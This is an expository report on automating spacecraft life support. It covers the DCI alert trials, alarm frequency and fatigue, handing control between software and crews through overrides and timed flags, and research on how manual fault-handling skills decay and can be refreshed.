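DCI went into service at Johnson's water laboratory on 28 January 2004, and its first real alarm came the same day. At about 5:30 am the control system lost communication, and the Prime's agent tried to page him. The three engineers shared one pager, carried by whoever was Prime, and its battery was dead. Laboratory staff who arrived before him saw a problem but did not call because they assumed he had already received the page. He found out when he got to work at 9:00.

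The automatic page had made matters slightly worse, because in earlier tests a colleague who noticed a problem would have phoned. The team bought pagers for all the control engineers and reminded everyone to call even when a page had gone out.

They then staged two failures, one on 2 March at a time the engineers knew in advance and one on 4 March at a time they did not. For the second, the team picked a time when the Prime was in an important meeting and the Backup was in another one off site. Resolving the problem still took only about an hour. Travel to the laboratory accounted for up to half of some repair times, a delay that a crew living beside the equipment would mostly avoid. The pager messages also made little sense to someone who could not see the rest of the display. The team concluded that a new assignment should name the task and give the reason for it, such as the anomaly or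 the Prime's failure to respond.

The notice software became dependable. At first the team restarted it three or four times a week to install new versions. From June 2004 to January 2005 they restarted it every 11 days on average, and it sometimes ran for 30 days without a break. A restart usually took less than ten minutes, and DCI warned its users beforehand. The notice rules needed tuning before notices reached the right people, but they worked reliably after that.

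An early fault was more worrying than the restarts. When the server that supplied data from the control system failed, it brought down every DCI process in the same Java environment. A failure in the equipment's software could therefore have stopped the software meant to report it. The team changed the connection so that the other processes would keep running. A crew would also need a watchdog timer to raise an alarm if the notice system itself stopped working.

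Pagers remained the weak point all year because engineers who had no other use for one forgot to carry it, switch it on or change the battery. This sometimes delayed critical notices by as much as ten hours. Handing the repair to the Backup could help only if the Backup's pager was working. Schreckenghost and colleagues called the pager problem one of the more surprising results and planned to try mobile phones.

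Ten hours is longer than the gap between the checks that the notices had replaced. Engineers now relied on DCI to contact them, so no regular check was left to catch a missed notice. Keeping a few checks would have reduced this risk. Suppose one notice in ten fails to arrive, and a missed notice always leads to harm if nobody is checking. For the microbes that starve in five hours, help would come too late one time in ten with notices alone, one time in six with checks every six hours alone, and one time in sixty with both, provided that missed notices are unrelated to the timing of faults.

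The team called its evidence that automatic assignment shortened repairs "anecdotal", but a year of daily use exposed problems that a short trial would have missed. One was that people left their pagers at home, which they are unlikely to do in the first week with a new device.

### How many station alarms signal a serious incident

A system that reliably alerts people will also send them alarms that turn out not to matter. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts 660 Class 2 alarms over the life of the International Space Station, or about 29 a year. A Class 2 alarm requires the crew or the ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage to the station. Vera also counts 33 incidents in the vehicle's systems that needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year.

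If each of those incidents set off exactly one Class 2 alarm, the share of alarms that signalled a serious incident would be

1.7 / 29 ≈ 0.06

or about one in seventeen. Dividing the totals, 33 by 660, gives one in twenty. The small difference probably arises because the two counts cover different periods.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as serious. Wu, Parisi and colleagues explain in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that an engineering expert chose the 33 incidents. An anomaly could qualify if it affected a critical system such as power or life support, used up an essential resource, or had no set procedure and might soon do harm. They also cite a broader count of 67 high-priority anomalies between 2000 and 2018, or about 3.5 a year, which would double the share to 12 per cent.

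The assumption of one alarm per incident is also doubtful. A single failure can set off alarms in several connected systems. With three alarms per incident, about 18 per cent of alarms would belong to a serious incident. But an incident that people discovered by watching the data might have set off no Class 2 alarm, which would lower the share. A fair estimate is roughly 5 to 20 per cent.

A new spacecraft would probably have more trouble than these averages suggest. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that the station had three or four urgent incidents a year in its early "burn-in" phase. A three-year Mars mission would have about 87 Class 2 alarms and five serious incidents at the station's average rates, or nine to twelve incidents at the burn-in rate. A Mars ship would be smaller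 than the station and have different equipment, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the problem.

Many of the remaining alarms may have reported real faults for which the crew or the ground had a procedure. Tom Uhlig, a flight director at the Columbus Control Centre in Germany, writes that controllers also often trigger alarms on purpose, for example when they reconfigure a system, which makes alarms common on the station. An astronaut who hears one still has to find out what caused it.

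### What false and frequent alarms do to people

In the first months of the notice test, two of the three alarms for lost communication were false. The Coordinator could set one off by accident while working on the control system. The Prime soon learned to check the DCI display that showed where everyone was and, if the Coordinator was in the laboratory, to phone him first. This was sensible because the Prime didn't have to guess whether the alarm was false, and if it was real, the Coordinator was already next to the equipment.

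Air traffic controllers in West Africa had a much worse alarm. *Short-term conflict alerts* warn that two aircraft may be about to come too close, and are one of the last barriers against a collision. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined all 315 such alerts from one control system over eleven months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4 per cent) false. One cause was that the system incorrectly combined position data from different sensors. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said false alerts had increased their workload and 10 said the alerts had reduced their situation awareness. These are self-reports, so they do not establish how much more slowly anyone would react to a true alert.

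People may also be poor judges of how many alarms they get. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes a large cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour, though its engineering officers estimated 22. On some vessels, a disturbance produced thousands of alarms within ten minutes. The cruise ship's officers may have stopped noticing most of the alarms, or may have counted only those they had to deal with. To judge whether a crew gets too many alarms, designers should count them in the log, because the crew's own estimate could be far too low.

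The station's Class 2 alarms sound about once every twelve or thirteen days, whereas the West African controllers had nearly one false alert a day. A crew is unlikely to stop noticing an alarm this rare. The greater risk is that after a dozen harmless alarms, they expect the next to be harmless too and respond slowly. The West African survey and the ship figures cannot show how strong this effect would be at such a low rate, and less urgent alarms would add to the total number of alarms.

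Designers can make alarms less of a nuisance without hiding information. Holden (2024), in *Alerts*, a NASA presentation on designing alarms for commercial space stations, distinguishes suppressing an alarm, which turns off the sound and lights but keeps the message, from inhibiting it, which removes the message as well. Suppression is usually better for planned work that is bound to trip an alarm, because someone who checks later can still see that the event happened. A time limit would restore the sound if a crew member forgot to.

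### When to interrupt, and how

In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues recognized that notices would interrupt people. They argued that software should consider what a person is doing before deciding whether and how forcefully to interrupt. It should also help the person return to the interrupted task and revise the day's schedule. They did not support this argument with an experiment. The DCI prototype had a place for an interruption service to do these things, but Martin and colleagues report that nobody had built it yet. The staged failure of 4 March provided a measure of how long the repair took, but not of how leaving an important meeting affected the Prime.

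Periodic checks also interrupt people, and three or four a day come to between 1,100 and 1,500 interruptions a year. By comparison, 29 urgent alarms a year are a small burden, even if only one or two of them turn out to be serious. The comparison is less favourable to alarms at night, when a false one wakes people who would not have got up for a check.

Station crews have told NASA that the tones for emergencies, warnings and cautions can be hard to tell apart in the first few seconds, especially on waking. The tones also do not identify the fault, so an astronaut has to float to a panel or laptop to find out what it is. Crews recommended flashing lights and spoken alerts for future vehicles. Holden writes that studies of spoken alerts, which are common in aircraft, found that people understood the problem faster, and that those away from a computer benefited most. When the software runs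 unattended, crews spend most of their day away from a computer.

How soon a problem will affect the crew is a better guide to how forcefully to interrupt them than how important the equipment is. An alert about a slow decline in water quality can wait until morning, but one about a cabin leak has to wake everyone. Holden's list of draft requirements for commercial stations includes an alert for values approaching their limits, which would give a crew more time to act. It would also produce more alerts, some for readings that would have recovered without help. DCI's settings suggest a way to handle these. An early alert could stay on the screen with little emphasis and become an immediate one if the reading kept moving towards its limit.

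## Passing control between software and people

An astronaut who responds to a notice may have to operate a pump or valve herself while software runs the rest of the equipment. If she switches all the software off, she has to do the rest of its work and loses its protection against faults. If she leaves it all on, it may undo her commands or treat their effects as a fault.

*Adjustable autonomy* lets people or software change, during operation, which of them does which task. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues wanted crews to be able to switch off all or part of the automation, because people would still have to calibrate sensors, repair machines and take some measurements by hand. In the 1997 air test, the four crew members spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even with engineers supporting them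 from outside around the clock.

### Ways to take over part of a system

People could step in at several levels in the tests at Johnson:

| What the person changed | Example | What the software went on doing |
|---|---|---|
| A setpoint or warning limit | The maximum pressure for a tube | All its usual work, with the new value |
| One automatic response | The biological processor's low-pressure shutdown | Running the processor and giving warnings |
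| One control task | Oxygen transfer in the air test | Carbon dioxide transfer |
| A whole unit | The evaporator, during a wick change | Running the other three water units |

A *setpoint* is the value that a controller tries to maintain. A person can change it to choose a different result and leave the software to work out how to reach it. Engineers in both tests could change setpoints and warning limits without stopping the software. In the water test, they could also replace a whole procedure, and the sequencer would use the new version the next time it ran that procedure. Bonasso and colleagues report that after the first month, the control engineers discussed such changes with the water team at a weekly meeting before making them.

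In the air test, engineers could suspend automatic control of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, redirect the gas themselves to try a new tactic, and then return to automatic control. They sent their commands through the control software, so it received every command, and it did not overwrite them while manual control was on. If an engineer had turned a valve by hand, the software could have detected the change only through a sensor.

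Taking a whole unit out of service affects the units connected to it. The evaporator's wick typically lasted 45 days, and the evaporator could not accept brine while staff replaced the wick. Staff used the display to signal to the other units that the evaporator was unavailable, and the reverse-osmosis unit then sent its brine to an overflow tank. Once the evaporator was running again, the brine went back to it. If the post-processor was out of service, the units upstream sent their water back to the feed tank or down the drain.

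### The "Purge By Staff" flag

About halfway through the water test, staff had to clear clogged tubes in the biological processor by hand. Clearing them often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. Removing the shutdown would have left the processor unprotected at other times, when low pressure could mean a leak.

The engineers added a "Purge By Staff" option to the main display. Selecting it set a flag in the sequencer's memory and started a twenty-minute timer. When the pressure fell too low, the shutdown procedure checked for the flag. If the flag was set, the procedure gave its usual warning but took no action. After twenty minutes, the timer cleared the flag.

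Without the timer, somebody would have had to remember to remove the flag. Suppose a technician clears a tube at 5 pm, forgets the flag and goes home. At 1 am a fitting comes loose and the pressure drops. The software displays a warning but leaves the pumps running. Nobody is in the laboratory to see it, so waste water could leak until staff arrive three or four hours later. With the timer, the shutdown would have been active again by 5:20 pm.

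The timer makes the likely mistakes fairly harmless. A technician who forgets to set the flag gets an unnecessary shutdown. If the job takes longer than twenty minutes, a shutdown may interrupt it, which is annoying but safe. The remaining risk is a real leak during the twenty minutes, when the software will only warn. This is acceptable if the technician stays beside the equipment, but not if she sets the flag and is called away.

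A restart could also defeat the timer if the sequencer's saved state included the flag but not the time remaining. The shutdown could then stay blocked indefinitely. Saving the flag's expiration time would prevent this.

### Checking the equipment before resuming

When a person finishes a manual job, the software should not simply continue where it stopped, because she may have left the equipment in a different state. *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (Malin and Schreckenghost, 2001) demonstrated a safer handover with a simulated air system. It combined 3T with Livingstone, a NASA program that diagnoses faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the equipment.

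In one scenario, a heat exchanger turned off unexpectedly, which Livingstone inferred from the lack of a temperature drop across the device. The sequencer could not turn it back on, so it prompted a person to do it. Normal control resumed only after Livingstone reported that the fault was gone. This check on the person's word matters because a machine can fail to start even when someone presses the right switch. In a second scenario, an air blower stopped and the sequencer restarted it without help.

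The water system had a simpler safeguard. The valve and pump checks that helped its sequencer restart after power cuts work equally well after manual repairs.

However, the software can check only what it has sensors for. Late in the water test, staff sometimes opened hand valves to release pressure from clogged tubes. If a hand valve has no position sensor, the software cannot detect that somebody left it open, except perhaps from persistently low pressure. It would have to ask the person to confirm that the valve is closed.

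Software can also check for mistakes during manual work. Dorais and colleagues imagine a crew member at a Mars base changing the evaporator's wick. The control software keeps running and warns her if she starts to remove the wick before turning the evaporator off. Malin and Schreckenghost made it a general principle that the automated system should keep operating even while a person is in control.

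### When several people and programs can give commands

The air test's rule that software must not overwrite a person's commands does not settle conflicts between two people. The water team accepted commands only from inside the laboratory for security reasons, which mostly avoided the problem, but several times team members wanted to restart a unit from home. Bonasso and colleagues wrote that remote control would first require a way to check who was sending a command, handle conflicting commands from two authorized people, and tell each sender what the command had done.

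A crewed spacecraft cannot avoid the problem in the same way. To human-rate a spacecraft, which means establishing that it is safe enough to carry people, NASA requires that the crew be able to monitor and control it wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an aborted flight. People must also be able to control it remotely under similar conditions. Neither requirement specifies whose command should prevail if commands conflict.

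Signal delay makes conflicts harder to notice. Suppose a controller on Earth sends a command at 10:00 to start a pump on a spacecraft 20 light-minutes away. At 10:10 an astronaut opens the pump to replace a seal. The command arrives at 10:20, but the controller cannot learn about the repair until 10:30, so only something on board can stop the pump from starting while the astronaut is working on it.

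The software could reserve the pump for the astronaut and reject everyone else's commands until she releases it. The reservation needs a reminder or a time limit in case she forgets to release it, but it should not expire while she is still working. Each command could also include the conditions its sender is relying on, such as "the pump is closed and available". The software would check these conditions when the command arrives and refuse it if they no longer hold. Cutting power to the pump at a physical switch would protect her even if the software failed.

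The designers of Gateway, the lunar station that NASA has paused, planned to arrange its control programs in a hierarchy headed by the Vehicle System Manager. A hierarchy establishes which program has higher authority, but the Vehicle System Manager also needs a way to detect manual actions, such as an astronaut closing a valve.

Other people also need to know about manual work, and the water team's phone calls and emails could easily miss someone. Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed a procedure tracker that uses sensor data to work out which step a person has reached, and asks the person when the data are not enough. A shared display then marks each step as complete, under way or still to come. They intended it for cases such as an astronaut on a spacewalk and a controller on the ground working through the same procedure. The display would also help the next person to check on the system,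 provided somebody answers the tracker's questions.

### Procedures that people and software share

The tracker was part of a larger effort to turn the station's written procedures into a form that both people and software could carry out. Kortenkamp and colleagues developed the Procedure Representation Language, in which each step can have one of three settings:

| Setting | Who acts |
|---|---|
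| Manual | A person performs the step and tells the software when it is done |
| Consent | The software performs the step after a person approves it |
| Automatic | The software performs the step as soon as its conditions hold |

One of the procedures written in 2007 for a new water distiller at NASA's Johnson Space Center filled the distiller's cold loop with purified water. The software first checked that the distiller was turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute. It then applied a vacuum, opened a valve to the product tank, opened the water valve, waited for a signal that the loop was full, and closed the water valve.

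If the crew chose the manual setting, a person would apply the vacuum and turn the valves, but the software would still check the distiller's speed first and end the procedure if the speed was wrong. The procedure in the published example also fails if it takes longer than 60 seconds. A person who has to find each valve on a display could easily take longer, so the manual version would probably need its own limit.

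Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, tried the same approach on a detailed simulation of the space station. They made a power switch trip unexpectedly, which cut off everything it supplied. They then ran the 16-step procedure for diagnosing the fault and limiting its effects, once with every step manual and once with eight steps automatic, and it worked both times. The second run seemed faster because nobody had to search through display pages to find a reading or command, but the evidence was anecdotal.

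Only the settings changed between the two runs. This helps in practice because NASA has to certify procedures before use, and recertifying one is expensive. If a procedure contains both manual and automated methods from the start, a crew could automate one step at a time as they come to trust the software, then return a step to manual control when they want to be more involved, which would also give them practice.

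A person can apply a setting to a whole procedure and make exceptions for individual steps. For example, a crew could make a shutdown automatic but require consent before the step that cuts power to a pump. The procedure's author limits these choices in advance. A step must stay manual if no sensor can confirm its result, and mission rules may require a person's approval for other steps.

When a crew member refused consent for a step, the prototype software stopped the whole procedure. If the refusal came at step ten, the first nine steps would already have taken effect, and somebody would have to finish the procedure or undo it. A crew member deciding whether to approve a step therefore needs to know what state the equipment will be in if she refuses.

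Writing the automatic steps also exposed gaps in the existing procedures, which often left out the conditions for starting a step because flight controllers had learned them in training. Writing these conditions down helps people as well as software, since an astronaut who trained a year ago may have forgotten why one valve has to close before another opens.

In *Adjustable Automation for Lunar Habitat Control*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (2008) extended the work to a testbed that simulated a habitat's life support, crew, spacewalks and power supply. They used it to explore these procedures for routine control and malfunctions.

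### Who should decide to shift control

In these procedures, a person chooses the settings within limits that the author and mission rules have fixed. She has information the software lacks, such as that a colleague is about to start a repair, and she knows which tasks she has kept for herself. But she may be asleep or unaware of the problem when a change becomes necessary.

Other researchers let the software decide when to transfer control. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe systems that calculate when transferring a task between a person and a machine would improve performance. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, describe others that take on more work when a person is overloaded, or deliberately do less when she is losing awareness. Such systems can react without waiting for her, but she may not realize that control has shifted. If software hands back control of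 the oxygen level without alerting her because she seems too passive, the level may go uncontrolled for a time. The software would need to keep control until she confirmed that she had taken over.

A third group relies on fixed rules, such as a list of actions the software may take, must take or must leave to a person. Engineers can test the rules before launch and crews can learn them, but a rule suits only the situations its writers expected.

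The water test combined all of these approaches. A person decided to block the shutdown, and a fixed rule restored it after twenty minutes. If the sequencer stopped communicating, the skill managers put their units into a safe state without human approval. This division makes sense because each decision went to the person or software that could make it reliably. A timer could not judge when a tube needed clearing, so staff decided when to block the shutdown. They might forget to restore it afterward, so the timer did that.

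### NASA's rules on overriding automation

Dorais and colleagues argue that crews must be able to disable automation because nobody can predict everything a Mars mission will encounter. A crew may need to run damaged equipment in a way its designers never intended, or try a repair that the software would treat as a fault. Software that can request help is also simpler to build than software that can handle every situation alone.

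NASA requires that the crew be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation," including automatic aborts and changes of configuration or mode. This applies only when switching to manual control will not cause a catastrophe. Because the requirement specifies "higher level" control, it may not cover protections built into individual machines. For example, a crew would have good reason to override a planner that kept restarting a damaged pump, but the requirement does not clearly entitle them to block the oxygen generator's own shutdown when hydrogen gets into the oxygen line.

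But NASA requires that functions whose loss would be catastrophic be able to run without help from Earth. *HR-39*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, also advises designers to allow for a crew that is absent or incapacitated, in which case the vehicle must be able to put itself into a safe state on its own.

If an astronaut permanently disables an automatic response and then falls ill, the software may no longer be able to keep the crew alive. A time limit like the one on the purge flag would satisfy both requirements in many cases. For longer repairs, the software could prompt the crew at intervals to confirm that the override is still needed. If nobody answers, it could restore the automatic response, provided the equipment is in a safe state to do so.

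NASA (2026) keeps its detailed human-factors requirements in a separate standard, which it last revised in July.

### What Gateway's designers planned

Gateway would have stood empty for long periods between crews. Badger, Hollaway and Taylor (2020), in *When the Eyes Don't Have It*, wrote that this complicated the usual practice of keeping a person involved in control, and called for major changes in how people and automation interact. The Vehicle System Manager was to run the station with little monitoring from Earth when nobody was aboard. With a crew aboard and full monitoring from the ground, it could switch to giving advice only.

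A crewed flight to Mars would fit neither arrangement. The crew would be aboard but usually busy with other work, and controllers on Earth would learn of urgent faults too late to help. If the software only gave advice, there would often be nobody free to act on it. The level of automation should therefore depend on whether someone is available to take over, rather than on whether anyone is aboard.

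### What engineers and astronauts prefer

In November 2023, Smith and colleagues interviewed five professionals from different space-robotics companies. The interviewees valued human oversight because people can grasp a situation as a whole, and they wanted systems to alert a person when something unexpected happened. But several distrusted people who take over in a hurry, and one worried about an operator "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant.

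One company let people abort its robot's operations because this increased their trust, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. Another interviewee gave astronauts a part in a task that did not need them, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Manual controls can therefore exist for reasons other than safety. Designers should know which reason applies, because a control meant mainly for reassurance still needs protection against use at the wrong time.

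Smith and colleagues recommend that software check people's decisions and that people check the software's. In life support, a program could warn an astronaut that opening a valve will drain a tank that another unit needs. She can ignore the warning if she knows the tank's sensor is faulty, but if the program refuses the command instead, she needs a way to override it. The people Smith and colleagues interviewed worked on robots and satellites, mostly as engineers and managers, so their views are more useful for raising design questions than for showing what crews want.

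For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey in mid-2025 to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people started the survey and 25 finished it. Of the 27 who started, 17 were analog astronauts and eight had flown in space.

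None of the 27 preferred fully autonomous AI. Sixteen chose collaboration between people and AI, and 14 chose to have people lead decisions and use AI as a tool, so some evidently chose both. Nearly all wanted to be able to override the AI at any time. They accepted only minimal risk of AI failure in life support but tolerated more in scientific experiments.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, assuming a random sample. But the respondents volunteered, perhaps because they had strong views about AI. Even in a random sample, if none of 27 people preferred full autonomy, nearly one in ten of the whole group still could. Chance alone still can't explain such a lopsided preference for human involvement. But the survey asked about hypothetical situations, and people who had lived with dependable control software for a year might answer differently.

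The most popular role for AI across the survey's scenarios was an "Assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. In one scenario, air escapes quickly through a small hole in the hull. An assistant that waited for a command would lose valuable minutes if the crew were asleep. Software could instead check that nobody would be trapped, close a hatch immediately, and let the crew reopen it. This would be faster and still give the crew the override that nearly all respondents wanted.

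## How fault-handling skill fades and how it can be kept

An astronaut who overrides the control software has to run the equipment herself, perhaps for the first time in months and when it is already malfunctioning. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries, explains why automation tends to leave people badly prepared for this.

### Bainbridge's argument

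Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including faults nobody could specify in advance. Running the plant every day used to prepare operators for such faults. Once software runs it, they get little of that practice but still have to handle the hardest faults.

Bainbridge observes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and then have trouble telling whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from the operator's own corrections. Yet taking over manual control requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

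Supervisors who rarely control a process also lose knowledge of it, because people quickly recall what they often use and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom lessons without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. The supervisors of the water test at Johnson Space Center had a similar advantage because they had built the control software, but astronauts would be more like the later generations.

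Her paper draws on other people's studies of process operators and reports no new experiment. It gives good reasons to expect skill to fade, but no estimate of how fast.

### Which skills fade fastest

Handling a fault can take three kinds of skill. If pressure is falling in the reverse-osmosis unit, an astronaut may need hand skill to adjust a pump smoothly or refit a tube without damaging it, memory for procedures to know which valve to close first, and diagnostic skill to work out that the trouble began in the biological processor upstream. Most life-support processes are slow and respond to commands from a screen, so hand skill matters mainly for repairs.

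Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on what people retain without practice. They measured the change as

d = (average score at the later test − average score just after training) / standard deviation

The loss of skill grew from almost nothing right after training to d = −1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would by then score lower than about 92 per cent of trainees did at the end of training.

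| Kind of task | Average d |
|---|---|
| Physical | −0.75 |
| Cognitive | −1.15 |
| Fixed sequence, such as a preflight check | −0.71 |
| Continuous, such as tracking or problem solving | −1.04 |
| Scored for speed | −0.32 |
| Scored for accuracy | −1.00 |

Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones, which is a concern for diagnosis. The result for fixed sequences surprised Arthur and colleagues, because earlier reviews had found them to fade faster than continuous tasks. That result does not show that people remember procedures better than diagnostic skills, since the continuous group mixes problem solving with hand skills such as tracking. The averages also combine all lengths of time without practice, and 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories.

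A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about thirteen. A flight to Mars takes roughly six to nine months, so an astronaut who last practised a repair just before launch could arrive with about half the accuracy she had gained.

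Skills used in spaceflight may not follow the average pattern. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1986 review of movement skills used in NASA spaceflight, in which speed deteriorated sooner than accuracy. That order would be better for life support, because a slow but correct repair does no harm if the fault leaves hours to act.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In a classic study of pilots, researchers trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

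Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied whether automation has the same effect on working pilots. They tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (A flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make.) Even so, the pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact.

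The pilots did worse at navigation, which they had to do without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and turns it onto each new leg of the route. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the flight without a navigation error.

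The experimenters also switched off the warning system without telling the pilots, then introduced three instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but only eleven compared that altimeter with the others. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose thoughts wandered more often (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. But the correlation may instead reflect that inattentive pilots were also inattentive during the test. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study shows which tasks they found difficult but can't show how much skill they had lost.

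### Doctors who work with AI

More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared how well doctors did without AI before and after its use became routine (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

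Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports on nineteen doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 procedures. They performed 795 colonoscopies without AI before it was introduced and 648 without it afterwards. They found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of the first group and 22.4 per cent of the second. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or severe.

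The patients before and after were different people, and something else may have changed at the centres. The link with AI remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The study period lasted about seven months, too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

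The doctors had kept doing colonoscopies, so lack of practice in handling the instrument cannot explain the drop. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk thought over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. If he is right, the doctors may have got out of the habit of searching hard. An astronaut who relies on software to find faults could lose that habit too, even if she repairs pumps every week.

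### The Progress collision with Mir

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, tried to dock an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control. Progress ships normally docked automatically, and this was a test of manual docking. The ship came in too fast and hit the station, puncturing its Spektr module. The crew had to disconnect the cables running through Spektr's hatch before they could seal the module off and stop the loss of air.

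Tsibliyev had been in orbit since February, so his last formal training was more than four months old. He had plausibly lost some skill, especially in judging when to brake. But he also lacked information that even a freshly trained pilot would have needed. He steered by a television picture from the approaching ship, in which Mir was hard to see against the clouds below. The radar that would have given distance and speed was off because controllers suspected it had disrupted the picture during an earlier attempt. His crewmates were supposed to measure the distance through a window with a handheld device, but they could not find the ship until it was close.

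That left the size of the station on the screen as his main guide to speed. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance:

size on screen ∝ 1 / distance

At a constant speed, the image grows slowly for most of the approach and very quickly at the end, when it is too late to brake.

The failed docking in March is the best evidence of how much the training gap mattered. Tsibliyev had been in space for less than a month, yet the ship still passed close to the station after his picture cut out. Poor information contributed to both failures, but only the June attempt followed a long gap in training. By June the crew were also tired after months of breakdowns and a fire. No one can tell from a single accident how much each cause contributed, but more practice alone would probably not have made the June test safe.

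### What is known about space crews

None of the experiments above tested astronauts. *Space Human Factors Research* (2025) introduces seven years of work by NASA's Human Research Program, across seven projects, on supporting more autonomous crewed missions. For life support, the most useful experiment would be to isolate a trained crew for several months with working equipment, then give them a fault they did not expect. Researchers would have to measure each person's first attempt, because people relearn quickly and a second attempt would hide much of the skill they had lost.

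Diagnostic skill can also be slow to develop. The water test's engineers took about six months to learn to tell hardware faults from software faults, even though frequent breakdowns gave them plenty of practice. A crew with more reliable equipment would learn more slowly.

Bonasso and colleagues expected future users to forget even how to work the interfaces. People who spend little time at a console would not remember their way around several separate displays, so the engineers called for more natural interfaces that could hold a dialogue with the user. In the meantime, they let engineers open the lead control engineer's operating notes from the equipment schematics. The rest of the team used these notes to judge whether the software was healthy.

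### Half an hour of practice

The most relevant experiments on retaining skills used a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, started from the theory that a learned skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve, partly because newer learning competes with it. If so, a short refresher should restore much of the skill.

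They trained 240 engineering students, 80 in each of three studies, to start up the plant. One study used a fixed sequence of 13 steps. Another added a branch, in which the operator had to check two temperatures and choose the matching steps. The last required two sequences at once. Training took two hours. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes:

- practice, with four start-ups and a manual to consult
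- a skill test, with a single start-up and no manual
- symbolic rehearsal, with exercises such as putting the steps in order, but no start-up

In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The table shows their mistakes as a percentage of all possible mistakes. Just after training, the group averages were 11 to 27 per cent.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | With a branch | Two sequences at once |
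|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Practice worked best overall. Students did worst on the start-up with a branch, which is the closest task to handling a fault. Those without a refresher had produced 396 litres of purified gas at their best attempt after training, but averaged 19 litres two weeks later. The practice group produced 106 litres and the skill-test group 160, both less than half of their earlier output. The four-minute time limit probably made the drop steeper than it would be for slow life-support equipment.

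Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time than practice. Their experiment does not establish this, because each refresher took about half an hour and the practice group did four times as many start-ups. The students were also beginners, and the gaps between sessions lasted weeks. Experienced astronauts would probably forget more slowly, but over a much longer period.

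People can also remember a procedure but become less able to carry it out. In two earlier experiments with 68 people each, *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) found that practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved skill. Symbolic rehearsal and a written-knowledge test preserved knowledge, but skill still declined moderately. A monthly quiz could therefore make a crew overconfident in their ability to carry out a procedure.

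Short refreshers have had some success in industry. In *What should I do now*, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after rehearsing emergencies in virtual reality. Because they were trainees, they may have been learning new skills as well as keeping old ones.

### What each remedy costs a crew

| Remedy | Crew time | Main evidence | Help with an unrehearsed fault |
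|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard simulation | About half an hour a session | Experiments with students and trainees | Good, if the faults vary |
| Scheduled manual operation | Minutes to hours | Bainbridge's reasoning; studies of practice in general | Some, by teaching what is normal |
| Refresher test | A few minutes, plus preparation | Mixed results with students | Little, if it repeats a known procedure |
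| Just-in-time instruction | None until a fault occurs | Use of reference notes in the water test | Little, if no procedure fits |
| Rotating duty | A short handover | Use in the water and notice tests, without a comparison | Depends on which faults occur |

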